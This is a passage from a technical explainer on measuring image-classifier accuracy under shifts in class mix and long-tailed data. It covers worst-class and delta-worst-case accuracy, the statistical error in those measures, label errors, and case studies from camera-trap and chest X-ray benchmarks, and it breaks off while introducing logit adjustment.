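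A test set with one enlarged class can reveal low accuracy on that class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this tweak-one shift and average the results over the choice of class. For a fixed classifier, that average is balanced accuracy, which can hide a weak class, so it is better to report the result for each enlarged class, or at least the lowest.

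Lipton and colleagues also draw mixes from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class mixes. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more uneven mixes, and $\alpha=1$ makes all mixes equally likely. If the per-class accuracies have standard deviation $s$, then the accuracy of a fixed classifier varies over the draws with standard deviation

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m\alpha+1}} .$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $s=20$ points, the spread is 6.0 points for 10 classes and 0.6 points for 1,000. Holding $m\alpha$ at 10 keeps the spread comparable, so a test with 1,000 classes would use $\alpha=0.01$.

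### Mixes that change over time

Tests of classifiers that adapt while in use need a stream of images. In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) let the class mix drift over the stream. In the last row of the table, $w_t$ can rise steadily from 0 to 1 or switch between the two values at regular intervals. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also includes an irregular version, in which $w_t$ keeps its value with a set probability at each step and otherwise switches.

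*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) used such streams on CIFAR-10, with 55% dogs in one mix and 55% cats in the other. Without adaptation, the classifier's average error was 11.6% both when the mix changed gradually and when it alternated, whatever the period. The error had to be the same because a fixed classifier's average accuracy over time equals its accuracy on the average mix. The average over the stream doesn't show how the error differed between the two mixes, which was 12.4% with dogs at 55% throughout and so must have been about 10.8% with cats at 55%.

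Methods that do well on simulated streams may also do badly on real ones. One method in the same paper adjusted its predictions to the estimated class mix of the last 100 images. It cut the error from 11.6% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 when the mix alternated with a period of 10,000 images. On a real stream of research papers, sorted by submission date, it raised the error from 27.2% to 30.1%. That was a text task, and the real stream may have involved more than label-prior shift, but a test on dated images from the intended setting is still worth having.

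### Reweighting or resampling

For a fixed classifier, putting a mix $g$ into the weighted sum gives its accuracy on that mix, so there is no need for a new test set. This reweighting is also more precise than removing images, because it uses all of them. If $n_i$ is the number of test images in class $i$, the standard error of the reweighted accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{g_i^2\,\mathrm{Acc}_i(1-\mathrm{Acc}_i)}{n_i}} .$$

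If every ImageNet-LT class has 50% accuracy, the standard error for the backward mix at a ratio of 50 is 0.32 points with reweighting and 0.45 points with the reduced set of about 12,500 images. Removing images instead of reweighting them therefore roughly doubles the variance.

Lipton et al. and Fang et al. sample with replacement, which avoids running out of images but adds no information. Drawing 5,000 images from a class that has 100 only repeats those 100. A standard error that treats all 5,000 as independent would be about a seventh of the correct size.

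The same reweighting works for precision when applied to the rows of the confusion matrix, each of which covers one true class. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example where class A stays at half of the images while class C grows and class B shrinks. Per-class accuracy for A stays at 75%, but precision for A falls from 86% to 80%, because the classifier mistakes some C images for A but never mistakes B for A.

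Resampling is necessary when the system's behaviour depends on the other images it receives. The method in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts* combines three networks with weights that it learns from unlabelled test images. On ImageNet-LT, learning the weights raised accuracy on the backward set from 49.8% to 53.1% and left accuracy on the balanced set at 58.8%. The per-class accuracies must have changed with the mix, so those measured on the balanced set would have given the wrong overall accuracy for the backward set. A simpler correction that takes only the class prior as input doesn't require resampling, because one can store the network's scores, recompute the predictions for each prior and then reweight the per-class accuracies.

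Both approaches reuse the same pictures, so they test only label-prior shift. They would not show the effect of a new camera or a new kind of background in one class.

### How much a few images can tell

If the test images of a class are independent, the number classified correctly follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of the class's accuracy is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Acc}_i(1-\mathrm{Acc}_i)/n_i}$. At 5% accuracy on 100 images, this is 2.2 percentage points.

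The formula fails when the measured accuracy is zero, because it gives a standard error of zero. It is better to calculate which true accuracies could plausibly have produced the result. If the true accuracy on class $i$ is $\mathrm{Acc}_i$, the chance of no correct answers in $n$ images is $(1-\mathrm{Acc}_i)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the true accuracy, which is 5.8% for 50 images.

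| Test images in the class | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Upper limit after no correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 63% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.3% |

The first row applies to iNaturalist 2018. A species with no correct predictions in that test set could still have a true accuracy above 60%, so worst-class accuracy measured there means very little.

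Real test images are often not independent. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), which classifies vibrations along an optical fibre, uses 120 test images per class and reports standard errors of 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points for per-class accuracy. It adds that images from one recording session may be correlated, so the true uncertainty may be larger. If 50 images come in ten groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they estimate accuracy about as precisely as 17 independent images would.

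*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of confidence intervals, found that when intervals in classification contained the true value less often than they should, class imbalance was nearly always the cause. It lists this among the problems no interval method can fix. Metrics that average over classes were also affected, because they give full weight to the badly measured minority classes.

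### The lowest of many noisy scores

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is exactly 80% on every class. Some classes will score below 80% by bad luck, and worst-class accuracy picks out the unluckiest. The expected result for test sets the size of those of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-LT is as follows:

| Classes | Test images per class | True worst-class accuracy | Expected observed value |
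|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 80% | 78% |
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 60% |

On average, the lowest observed class score is at or below the true worst-class score. It can't exceed the observed score of the class that is truly worst, and that score is right on average. This downward bias is small if one class is far below the rest, since that class will then come last almost every time, and large if many classes are close to the bottom.

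Sampling noise alone does not explain the minima of 2% to 5% that Du and Wu found on CIFAR-100-LT. Even if all 100 classes had a true accuracy of 20%, the chance that any class would score 5% or less is about 0.2%. But these minima are too noisy to rank the methods reliably, because the difference between 2% and 5% has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which tests image classifiers on groups defined by class and style, models group accuracies as independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, the expected worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups grows, even if the groups are no harder.

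The group that scores worst also often changes from one evaluation to the next. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used CivilComments, a set of online comments grouped by the identities they mention, and repeatedly resampled its test examples at random. The group that came last in the original data came last in fewer than half of the resamples. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares four groups. When each group had its own decision threshold, the group that most often came last did so in only 30 to 41% of evaluations, not far above the 25% expected if all four were tied. The paper therefore reports the worst score without naming the group.

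### Delta-worst-case accuracy has the same bias

The usual estimate of delta-worst-case accuracy puts the observed per-class accuracies $\hat a=(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_m)$ into the definition in place of the true ones, $a$. Let $G$ be the set of priors within $\delta$ of the reference, fixed before looking at the test results. The estimate is $f(\hat a)$, where

$$f(a)=\min_{g\in G}\sum_i g_i a_i .$$

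For each fixed $g$ the sum is linear in $a$, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat a)]\;\le\;f(\mathbb{E}[\hat a])=f(a),$$

because each observed accuracy is right on average. The estimate is therefore too low on average, or at best correct. In concrete terms, the search finds the prior that is worst for the observed accuracies, so it gives extra weight to classes that had bad luck.

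The bias in estimated delta-worst-case accuracy is zero at $\delta=0$ and can grow with $\delta$, up to the bias in worst-class accuracy. For 1,000 classes with 50 images each and a true accuracy of 80% in every class, the estimate is about 74% at $\delta=0.5$ and 72% at $\delta=1$, compared with 60% for the worst class. Delta-worst-case accuracy at a moderate $\delta$ is much less sensitive to noise than worst-class accuracy because it spreads the weight over many classes.

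### Reducing the error

The best remedy is more test images, which need not be spread evenly across classes. With 1,000 classes, a team could test 50 images of each and then collect 200 fresh images for each of the 20 classes with the lowest accuracy. This adds 4,000 images to the original 50,000 and cuts the standard error for a class with 60% accuracy from 6.9 points to 3.5. The team must score the fresh images separately, because it used the old ones to select the classes. For some rare classes, there may be no more images to collect.

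A team can also split the existing test set, find the worst class on one half and measure its accuracy on the other. This second measurement is right on average for the selected class, but that class may not be the true worst, so the split estimate on average equals or exceeds the true worst-class accuracy. The same holds for delta-worst-case accuracy if the team finds the worst prior on one half and applies it to the other. The usual estimate is too low on average, so reporting both gives a rough range.

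Splitting the test set works badly when the accuracy of each class is poorly measured even before the split. Suppose one class has a true accuracy of 60%, the other 999 have 80%, and each half contains 25 images per class. The weak class would be identified from the first half only about one time in five.

The Bonferroni correction adjusts confidence intervals for the number of classes, $m$, by dividing the permitted error rate by $m$, so that all $m$ intervals contain their true values together with at least 95% probability. Suppose the lowest-scoring of 1,000 classes has 30 of 50 images correct. The ordinary exact interval runs from 45% to 74%, which would exclude the true value if every class had a true accuracy of 80%. The corrected interval runs from 31% to 84%. Corrected intervals this wide can still identify a class that fails completely, because the upper limit is 19% when none of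 50 images are correct.

Corrected intervals for per-class accuracy also give limits for worst-class and delta-worst-case accuracy. Neither metric can fall when a class's accuracy rises, so computing it from all the lower limits gives a valid lower limit, and using all the upper limits gives a valid upper limit.

Shrinkage moves each class's noisy estimate towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the class has fewer images. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) recommends such methods for subgroups in clinical trials, where people tend to read too much into extreme results. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) takes a related approach, estimating each group's score from features it shares with other groups. It reports that this is much more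 accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups, and gives reliable results even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

Shrinkage can hide the failing class that the test is meant to find. If true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a standard form of shrinkage amounts to adding 15 imaginary test images to each class, 12 of them correctly classified. A class with 0 of 50 correct then gets an estimate of 12/65, or 18%. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) likewise predicts larger bias for subgroups that really differ from the rest. Shrinkage seems useful for showing the general pattern of accuracies, but any estimate for a class suspected of failing should be reported with its raw count.

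A smoothed minimum, such as the average of the few lowest class accuracies, may help less than hoped. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* found that smoothed scores replicated better mainly because they ranked the alternatives in almost the same order as the plain mean did.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Label errors distort accuracy on rare classes more when the test set is long-tailed. Suppose a common class has 1,000 images and a rare one has 10, and annotators give 1% of the common images the rare label. The rare class now appears to have 20 images, half of them mislabeled, so a perfect classifier would score only 50% on it.

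Label errors can distort worst-class accuracy even on a balanced test set. If 10% of the images labelled as one class belong to other classes, a perfect classifier scores 90% on that class. Worst-class accuracy tends to select classes with many label errors, because these errors usually lower the scores of good classifiers.

The natural response to possible label errors is to recheck the labels, starting with the lowest-scoring classes. The annotator should see all the images in those classes without the classifier's predictions. Rechecking only the apparent mistakes can remove errors that count against the classifier but not those that count in its favour. If rechecking is impossible, one can compute the score under a range of plausible label-error rates and report the lowest and highest results. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) does this for groups whose membership is only estimated.

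### Validation data and repeated training

Many methods have settings to tune, such as the size of an offset or when to stop training, and benchmarks often supply balanced validation data for this. Places-LT has 20 validation images for each of its 365 classes, although its smallest class has only 5 training images. A practitioner with 20 more images of such a class would probably want to train on them. Results tuned on the validation set may therefore be better than the same method would achieve in practice.

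Realistic validation data have the opposite problem, because they contain too few tail images. Fang and colleagues hold out 10% of each class, which is half an image for a class of five. Wei, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Label Shift Correction for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, point out that having so few tail images makes the confusion matrix hard to estimate. Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn, gives one prediction for every tail image. But a class of five images still yields only five predictions, so a team with such data can't reliably tune for the worst class.

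Picking the best of many settings by worst-class accuracy also favors settings that scored well by chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* estimated how much apparent improvement chance alone would produce when choosing among prompts for a language model, and found it was about three times as large for the worst-group score as for balanced accuracy on the whole test set. The final score must therefore come from images that weren't used to choose the setting. Hong and colleagues, who had no validation set for iNaturalist 2018, fixed the length of training in advance and reported the accuracy at the end, which is safer than reporting the highest test accuracy reached during training.

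Retraining the same network with a different random seed changes its per-class accuracies. *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts* reports no error bars, noting in its checklist that "common practice in long-tailed recognition does not report error bars". Other papers report a spread, but not always over training runs. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* used three seeds, but they changed only which test images it drew. *Stylized Meta-Album* covers more variation, with ten selections of classes and styles and five seeds for each.

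Worst-class accuracy can be combined over seeds by averaging the minimum from each run or by taking the minimum of the class means. If two classes score 20% and 60% in one run and 60% and 20% in the next, the first method gives 20% and the second gives 40%. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which studies worst-group results outside image classification, uses the first method. That is usually the right choice, because users receive one trained network and not an average of several. The second method is useful for checking whether some class is weak in every run.

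Extra seeds don't remove the bias from a small test set, because every run is scored on the same images. A comparison of two methods should use their difference within each run and on each test image, since both methods are scored on the same images, which may happen to be easy or hard. The same paper warns that checking whether the methods' separate intervals overlap does not test the difference.

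### A reporting procedure

For a fixed classifier, the following steps need only one labelled test set:

1. Before testing, write down the expected class mix, the reference prior, the direction of the KL divergence and the values of $\delta$. If records from different sites or seasons exist, include their mixes.
2. Collect equal numbers of test images per class where possible, and keep images from the same patient, photographer or recording session out of the training data. State the number of images in the smallest test class.
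3. Choose all settings on separate validation data, and state how many images per class it contained. If it was balanced, repeat the choice with data that a practitioner would have.
4. Train with several seeds and save the prediction for every test image.
5. Publish the number correct and the number tested for each class, with exact intervals corrected for the number of classes. The full confusion matrix is better still, because readers can then compute precision for any mix.
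6. Use the per-class accuracies to compute overall accuracy on the expected mix, balanced accuracy, worst-class accuracy and the delta-worst-case curve. Do this within each run, then give the mean and spread over runs.
7. Next to worst-class and delta-worst-case accuracy, give the estimates from a split test set, and name the classes with the most weight in the worst prior.
8. Recheck the labels of the lowest classes, collect fresh images of them if possible, and report the results on the fresh images separately.

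If the classifier adapts to the images it receives, steps 5 to 7 need a resampled test set or stream for each mix. The team should report accuracy on each one and how many distinct images it contains.

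## Does the failure occur in data that was not artificially skewed?

Yes, classifiers trained on naturally skewed data can also miss nearly every image of some rare classes. The cause is harder to establish than on artificial benchmarks, because rare classes in natural data may also be harder to recognise or more poorly labelled. External test sets also tend to come from different places and cameras, so label-prior shift may not be the only reason for a drop in accuracy.

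### Animals in camera traps

The North America Camera Trap Images dataset (NACTI) contains 3.7 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, in 48 animal classes. More than half of the pictures show domestic cows, while six classes have fewer than 20 pictures each. *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (Liu and Burghardt, 2025) capped every class at 100,000 images, leaving 816,495, and set aside a random tenth for testing. The best network was a ResNet-50 trained with a loss that sets wider margins for rarer classes and a schedule that lowers the learning rate when progress stalls. It correctly classified 99.40% of all test images and 99.22% of those from tail classes.

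This test was easy because camera traps take bursts of nearly identical frames, and a random split puts frames from the same burst in both the training and test sets. Together, the six smallest classes also have only about a dozen of the roughly 81,650 test images, so the network could get all of those wrong and lose less than 0.02 percentage points of overall accuracy.

Liu and Burghardt then tested the network on ENA24, another camera-trap collection, using the nine species that also occur in NACTI. All nine are tail classes. Accuracy fell to 52.55%.

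| Species | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 344 | 87.79% |
| American black bear | 475 | 77.05% |
| Virginia opossum | 725 | 65.79% |
| Bobcat | 333 | 61.26% |
| Red fox | 413 | 54.72% |
| Eastern gray squirrel | 312 | 45.51% |
| Striped skunk | 297 | 21.55% |
| Wild turkey | 427 | 0% |
| Horse | 63 | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is 46.0% and worst-class accuracy is zero. With a uniform reference over the nine species, delta-worst-case accuracy at $\delta=0.5$ is about 16%. Sampling error can't explain the zero accuracy on two species, since misclassifying all of even 63 independent images would put the true accuracy below 5%.

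Liu and Burghardt attribute the failure to a combination of class imbalance and changes in the pictures. The network's wrong answers for horses fit the first explanation well, since it labelled 28 of the 63 as domestic cows and 19 as red deer, both very common in training. Its wrong answers for turkeys fit less well. It labelled 113 turkeys as wild boar, another common class, but 193 as "unidentified bird", which is correct but vague. Some of the turkey failure therefore comes from overlapping classes in the label list.

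Most training pictures of turkeys are clear outdoor shots, whereas many in the outside set are dark, blurred or partly blocked. Horses in the outside set often appear at night, in infrared, or with only part of the body in view. Label-prior shift alone would not change each species' accuracy from the home test. Tail classes as a group scored 99.22% there, so most of the drop almost certainly comes from the new pictures and from a home score that the bursts had inflated.

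An extended version of the study, *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026), adds two more outside test sets. The same network scored 63.75% accuracy on images from the Caltech Camera Traps, which again show only tail species. It scored 35.71% on the Missouri Camera Traps, even though that set includes two head classes: red deer and wild boar. It recognised 65.48% of the red deer and 0.05% of the wild boar, but the paper gives no image counts for the two species. A common class can evidently fail as badly as a rare one when the setting changes.

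Liu and Burghardt argue that training methods for long-tailed data favour rare species at the expense of common ones, and that this left the common ones fragile. Their results don't support this very well. On the Missouri images, ordinary cross-entropy with the same schedule did worse overall, at 31.91%. The wild boar score was already 0.00% before they added the schedule that they say made the problem worse. Differences between the two datasets' images, or perhaps a mismatch in their labels, seem a more likely cause.

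### When only the prevalence changes

*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) covers 30 medical classification tasks and finds that ignoring a change in prevalence can seriously damage a classifier's calibration (how well its stated probabilities match the real frequencies), its decision threshold and the estimate of its performance. An earlier version, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), created the shifts by subsampling, which changed the class mix but not the appearance of each class.

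The knee study's proportions show why calibration gets worse on the ordinary mix. If the network is well calibrated on the enriched development mix, half of the scans it scores at 50% show the artery variant. Variants make up 37.7% of that mix, or odds of 0.605 to 1, but only 6.0% of the ordinary mix, or odds of 0.064 to 1, which is 9.5 times lower. If the scans within each class look the same in both mixes, the odds for a scan scored at 50% fall by the same factor, from 1 to about 0.105, so only about 10% of those scans show the variant. A doctor who used 50% as the cut-off would be acting on many scans that are probably normal.

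The RARE25 challenge measured the effect on precision. It asked teams to detect early cancer and precancerous tissue (neoplasia) in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that doctors monitor because it can turn into cancer. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, the training set had 2,937 normal images and 158 with neoplasia, and the test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia. The organisers first scored each system on the full test set, where 12% of images show neoplasia. They then kept all the normal images and repeatedly drew about 232 of the neoplasia images, giving a ratio of 100 normal images to each one with neoplasia.

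Each system's threshold was set so that it caught 90% of the neoplasia. On the full set, 32.0% of the images flagged by the winning system showed neoplasia. With 100 non-neoplastic images for every neoplastic one, 3.5% did.

Label-prior shift accounts for almost all of this drop, and the system was no worse at telling neoplasia images from normal ones. To have 32.0% precision on the full set, the system must have flagged about 6,200 normal images, or 27% of them. If it flags the same 6,200 and catches 90% of 232 neoplasia images, its precision is 3.3%, very close to the reported figure.

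Another entry shows how little overall accuracy reveals about performance on such data. The SAINTS team's system classified 97.25% of its validation images correctly but detected 65.6% of the neoplasia images (21 of 32). Labeling every image normal would have given an accuracy of 94.8%.

Changes in the images affected RARE25 too. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals and the organisers' own images from twelve, although all were taken with the same model of endoscope. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, can help detect such changes because it doesn't depend on prevalence. The University of Tokyo team's AUROC averaged 0.946 in cross-validation on the training data but was 0.771 on a separate development set. A different share of neoplasia can't cause such a fall, so a change in the images is the likelier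 reason. Some training images also had compression artefacts that the test images lacked.

### Why chest X-rays need other metrics

A chest X-ray can show an enlarged heart, a fracture and a pacemaker at once. A network that classifies it therefore makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each finding, which is called multi-label classification. The shares of images with each finding no longer add up to 1, so a single class prior can't describe the mix of findings.

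The SAINTS team's results showed that plain accuracy is nearly useless for rare findings. Recall alone can also mislead, because it rewards too many positive predictions. Worst-class accuracy exposes a single-label classifier that always predicts the same class, but a multi-label network can reach 100% recall on every finding by predicting that all of them are present in every image.

Chest X-ray studies therefore rely mainly on AUROC and average precision, which both measure how well the network's scores rank the images. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each image that has the finding, going down the ranking from the highest score. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its average precision roughly equals the prevalence. This means average precision changes under label-prior shift even if the network ranks images as well as before.

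Neither metric depends on a threshold, so neither shows whether the network would report a finding. Determining that requires recall and precision at the chosen threshold.

### Rare findings in chest X-rays

*CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on X-rays from one American hospital. The 258,871 training images and 78,946 test images came from a random split of patients, so neither prevalence nor appearance changed much between them. The winning system found 85% of all positive labels in the test set, but its mean recall over the 40 findings was only 47.5%. Its recall was zero for four findings: infarction, pulmonary embolism, and two kinds of partial lung collapse (lobar and rounded atelectasis).

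The zero for pulmonary embolism must have been measured on at least 220 images, because the third-placed system found 0.4% of them, and a single image would be a larger share of a smaller set. The failure is much the same as on the artificial benchmarks, but here it occurred without deliberate skewing or a shift.

The threshold explains part of the failure. For rounded atelectasis, the winning system's average precision was 0.053, while a random ranking would have scored below 0.01. The system tended to give images with this finding higher scores than others, but never high enough to pass the threshold for reporting it.

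Errors in the labels, which a rule-based program extracted from radiologists' reports, also affect the measured accuracy. Lin and colleagues compared such labels with human annotations of 406 reports and found that only 16% of the "lung lesion" labels were correct. If that figure holds for the whole test set, a perfect classifier would appear to miss 84% of lung lesions, and the winner appeared to miss 85%. The estimate is rough because so few of the 406 reports mention a lesion, but it means that nobody can tell from this test how well the system recognises lung lesions.

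The winner's mean average precision was 0.567 for findings in more than 10% of training images and 0.136 for those in fewer than 1%. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognises rare findings much less well, but average precision tends to be lower for rare findings anyway. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *Med-AR*, report both metrics on three public datasets, with labels taken from reports. They split the findings in each dataset into thirds by frequency. These are the results of their best model on each:

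| Dataset | Findings | AUROC, head | AUROC, tail | Average precision, head | Average precision, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 110 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.443 | 0.144 |
| CheXpert | 115 | 0.857 | 0.879 | 0.398 | 0.115 |
| PadChest | 29 | 0.857 | 0.914 | 0.471 | 0.507 |

On MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied the 2024 competition's images, the model ranked images about as well for tail findings as for head findings. Most of the gap in average precision probably comes from the rarity of the tail findings. Their low average precision matters in practice, because a doctor would still face many false alarms for each rare finding, but it isn't evidence that the model recognizes them less well. PadChest is a milder case because Prabhu and colleagues kept only its 29 most frequent findings. These group means can also hide an individual finding on which the model fails. The rarest findings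 in MIMIC-CXR would have only four or five positive images among the 21,466 in the test set.

Some common findings are hard to see. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports that on the ChestX-ray14 dataset, AUROC rose from 0.73–0.76 for the most common findings to 0.81–0.83 for the rarest, across three network designs. The most common finding, infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung), was also the hardest, while the rare ones tend to look distinctive. On CheXpert, the same code gave the opposite order, with 0.84 for common findings and 0.78 for rare ones. Prabhu and colleagues, however, found a slight advantage for rare findings on CheXpert when using a much finer list. Whether rare findings are harder seems to depend on the dataset and on how the findings are divided.

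### How a few X-rays can decide a ranking

The 2026 edition of the competition used better labels but a much smaller test set. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 30 findings on 1,400 X-rays with labels that radiologists had reviewed. The training set had 142,928 X-rays from the same Spanish collection, PadChest, with labels taken from reports. Dong and colleagues conclude that performance falls consistently as findings become rarer, but the winner's mean average precision was higher on very rare findings (0.826) than on rare ones (0.468), which appear in 0.1% to 1% of images.

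Hydropneumothorax, air and fluid around the lung, helps explain the anomaly. The six leading systems had average precisions of 1.000, 0.013, 0.003, 0.167, 0.009 and 0.008 on it. If only one test image shows a finding, average precision is 1 divided by that image's rank, so 1.000 means the image ranked first and 0.167 means it ranked sixth. These scores very likely came from a single X-ray. The winner also scored 1.000 on emphysema, where the runner-up scored 0.121. These two findings account for about 60% of the winner's overall lead, so a handful of images may have produced most of it.

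How well a system ranked the images was also a poor guide to its recall at a fixed threshold. The winner had a mean average precision of 0.585 and a mean recall of 30%, while the third-placed system had a lower mean average precision, 0.460, but a mean recall of 51%. The fifth-placed system had a respectable AUROC of 0.859 but a mean recall of 6%. *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, by that system's developer, Sulake (2026), reports a mean average precision of 0.522 on a development set and 0.395 on the official test.

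A second task in the same competition tested systems on six findings that had no training labels, using images from two sources. All three leading systems scored higher on outside images from an American research hospital than on images from the Spanish collection. The outside set had only 79 images, including three of infarction and one of osteopenia (low bone density). Scoliosis appeared in 35% of them, compared with 80% of the Spanish images. The two sets also differed in resolution, camera position and how the organisers selected cases. Dong and colleagues are right to treat the comparison as exploratory, because no one can separate the effect of the class mix from the effects of these other differences.

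### Systems in use

None of these studies follows a classifier through everyday use and reports its accuracy on each class. The closest evidence comes from MLWIC2, a species-recognition tool trained on more than 3 million images from 18 North American studies. According to Liu and Burghardt, its developers reported 96.8% accuracy on their own data. On outside datasets, the correct species was among the tool's top five guesses for 65.2% to 93.8% of images. Recall was lower for rare species even though the developers had capped the number of images of common ones, but Liu and Burghardt give no figures for individual species.

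Prabhu and colleagues, who work for the medical-imaging company Qure.ai, also tested their models on 242,965 of the company's X-rays from several hospitals. AUROC was 0.90 for common findings and 0.93 for rare ones. These are averages for research models on stored images, so they don't show how a product performs in a clinic.

Such evidence takes a lot of work to collect. A hospital that checks only the X-rays its software flags can measure precision, but it won't see the cases the software missed. To measure recall, it must also check a random sample of the unflagged images. If a finding is present in 0.1% of X-rays, checking 10,000 random ones would turn up about ten cases.

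## Can correcting a trained model's outputs restore its rare classes?

Correcting a trained network's outputs can restore a rare class that the network can distinguish but seldom predicts. For example, a lower threshold would have let the winning system in the 2024 chest X-ray competition detect some cases of rounded atelectasis. Such corrections need no retraining, and they often raise balanced accuracy by several points on standard benchmarks. They improve worst-class accuracy less, and it stays below 10% on long-tailed CIFAR-100 even with the best correction tested there.

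### The correction from Bayes' rule

Suppose a network has learned the class probabilities that hold under the training mix. By Bayes' rule, these are

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p_{\text{train}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)} .$$

The same rule holds in the new setting, and under label-prior shift $p(x\mid y)$ is the same in both. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)} .$$

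The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The correction is therefore to multiply each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share. A network's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its scores $z_y$, so adding the logarithm of that ratio to each score has the same effect:

$$z'_y=z_y+\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)} .$$

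Here is the correction for one image, with three classes and two possible new mixes:

| Class | Share in training | Network's probability | Corrected for equal shares | Corrected for shares of 5, 15 and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 14% | 1% |
| B | 15% | 25% | 31% | 9% |
| C | 5% | 15% | 55% | 89% |

The network assigns its highest probability to A, but that probability is lower than A's share of the training set, so the image is evidence against A. Its probability for C is three times C's share, and C becomes the top prediction once the outputs are corrected for equal class shares.

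With two classes, the correction only moves the threshold. The likelihood ratio, $p(x\mid\text{rare})/p(x\mid\text{common})$, doesn't depend on the priors, so a change in the class mix alters only the value the ratio has to exceed. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) builds on this property. In the earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions mixed 99:1, correcting for equal shares moves the threshold from 2.30 to 0 and raises accuracy on the rare class from 9.7% to 84%.

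If the network's probabilities are exact, the corrected classifier has the highest possible overall accuracy on the new mix of classes. For a uniform mix, that means the highest possible balanced accuracy. The corrected classifier may not have the highest possible worst-class accuracy, though. If the new mix makes a class rarer, the correction lowers accuracy on that class.

### After training or inside the loss

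Researchers call this correction logit adjustment because a network's raw scores are called logits. The name covers two methods, and one of them, post-hoc logit adjustment, changes the scores of a trained network. If class $i$ has $n_i$ of the $N$ training images, this method subtracts $\alpha\ln(n_i/N)$ from that class's score. With $\alpha=1$ this is the Bayes correction for equally common classes, but practitioners often tune $\alpha$ on validation images.

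The other method adds the offset to the scores inside the training loss:

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\,z_y+\alpha\ln(n_y/N)}}{\sum_k e^{\,z_k+\alpha\ln(n_k/N)}} .$$

After training, the network predicts from its scores without the offset. Because the offset favours the head classes during training, the network has to learn higher scores for the tail classes to fit the same labels. Balanced softmax uses this loss with $\alpha=1$.

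If the network could learn the probabilities perfectly, the two methods would give the same classifier for $\alpha=1$. In practice, the offset changes what the network learns. In standard training on CIFAR-100-LT, the smallest class's weight vector starts with a total pull of about 5 from its own images and a push of about 108 from all the others. The offset makes the network's initial probability for each class equal that class's share of the training data, which lowers it from 1% to 0.046% for the smallest class. This reduces the push to about 5, equal to the pull. The pull and push also start out equal for every other class.

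*Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) reports a balanced accuracy of 47.6% for standard training on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. Post-hoc adjustment by class counts raised this to 52.9%, and training the whole network further with the adjusted loss gave 57.4%. Some of the gain from further training may come from the 4,000 iterations it added to the original 20,000, rather than from the adjusted loss.

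Post-hoc adjustment is easier to target at a non-uniform class mix, because only the offsets need to change. The same paper compared methods on ImageNet-LT using a test set with a reversed long tail and an imbalance ratio of 50. Balanced softmax, which always targets a uniform mix, scored 39.7%, while a network with standard training, corrected for the true test mix, scored 49.0%. On the uniform test set, the two were half a point apart.

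### Estimating the new mix from unlabelled images

In that comparison, the method used the true class proportions of the test set. If these are unknown, a team can estimate them from unlabelled images in two main ways.

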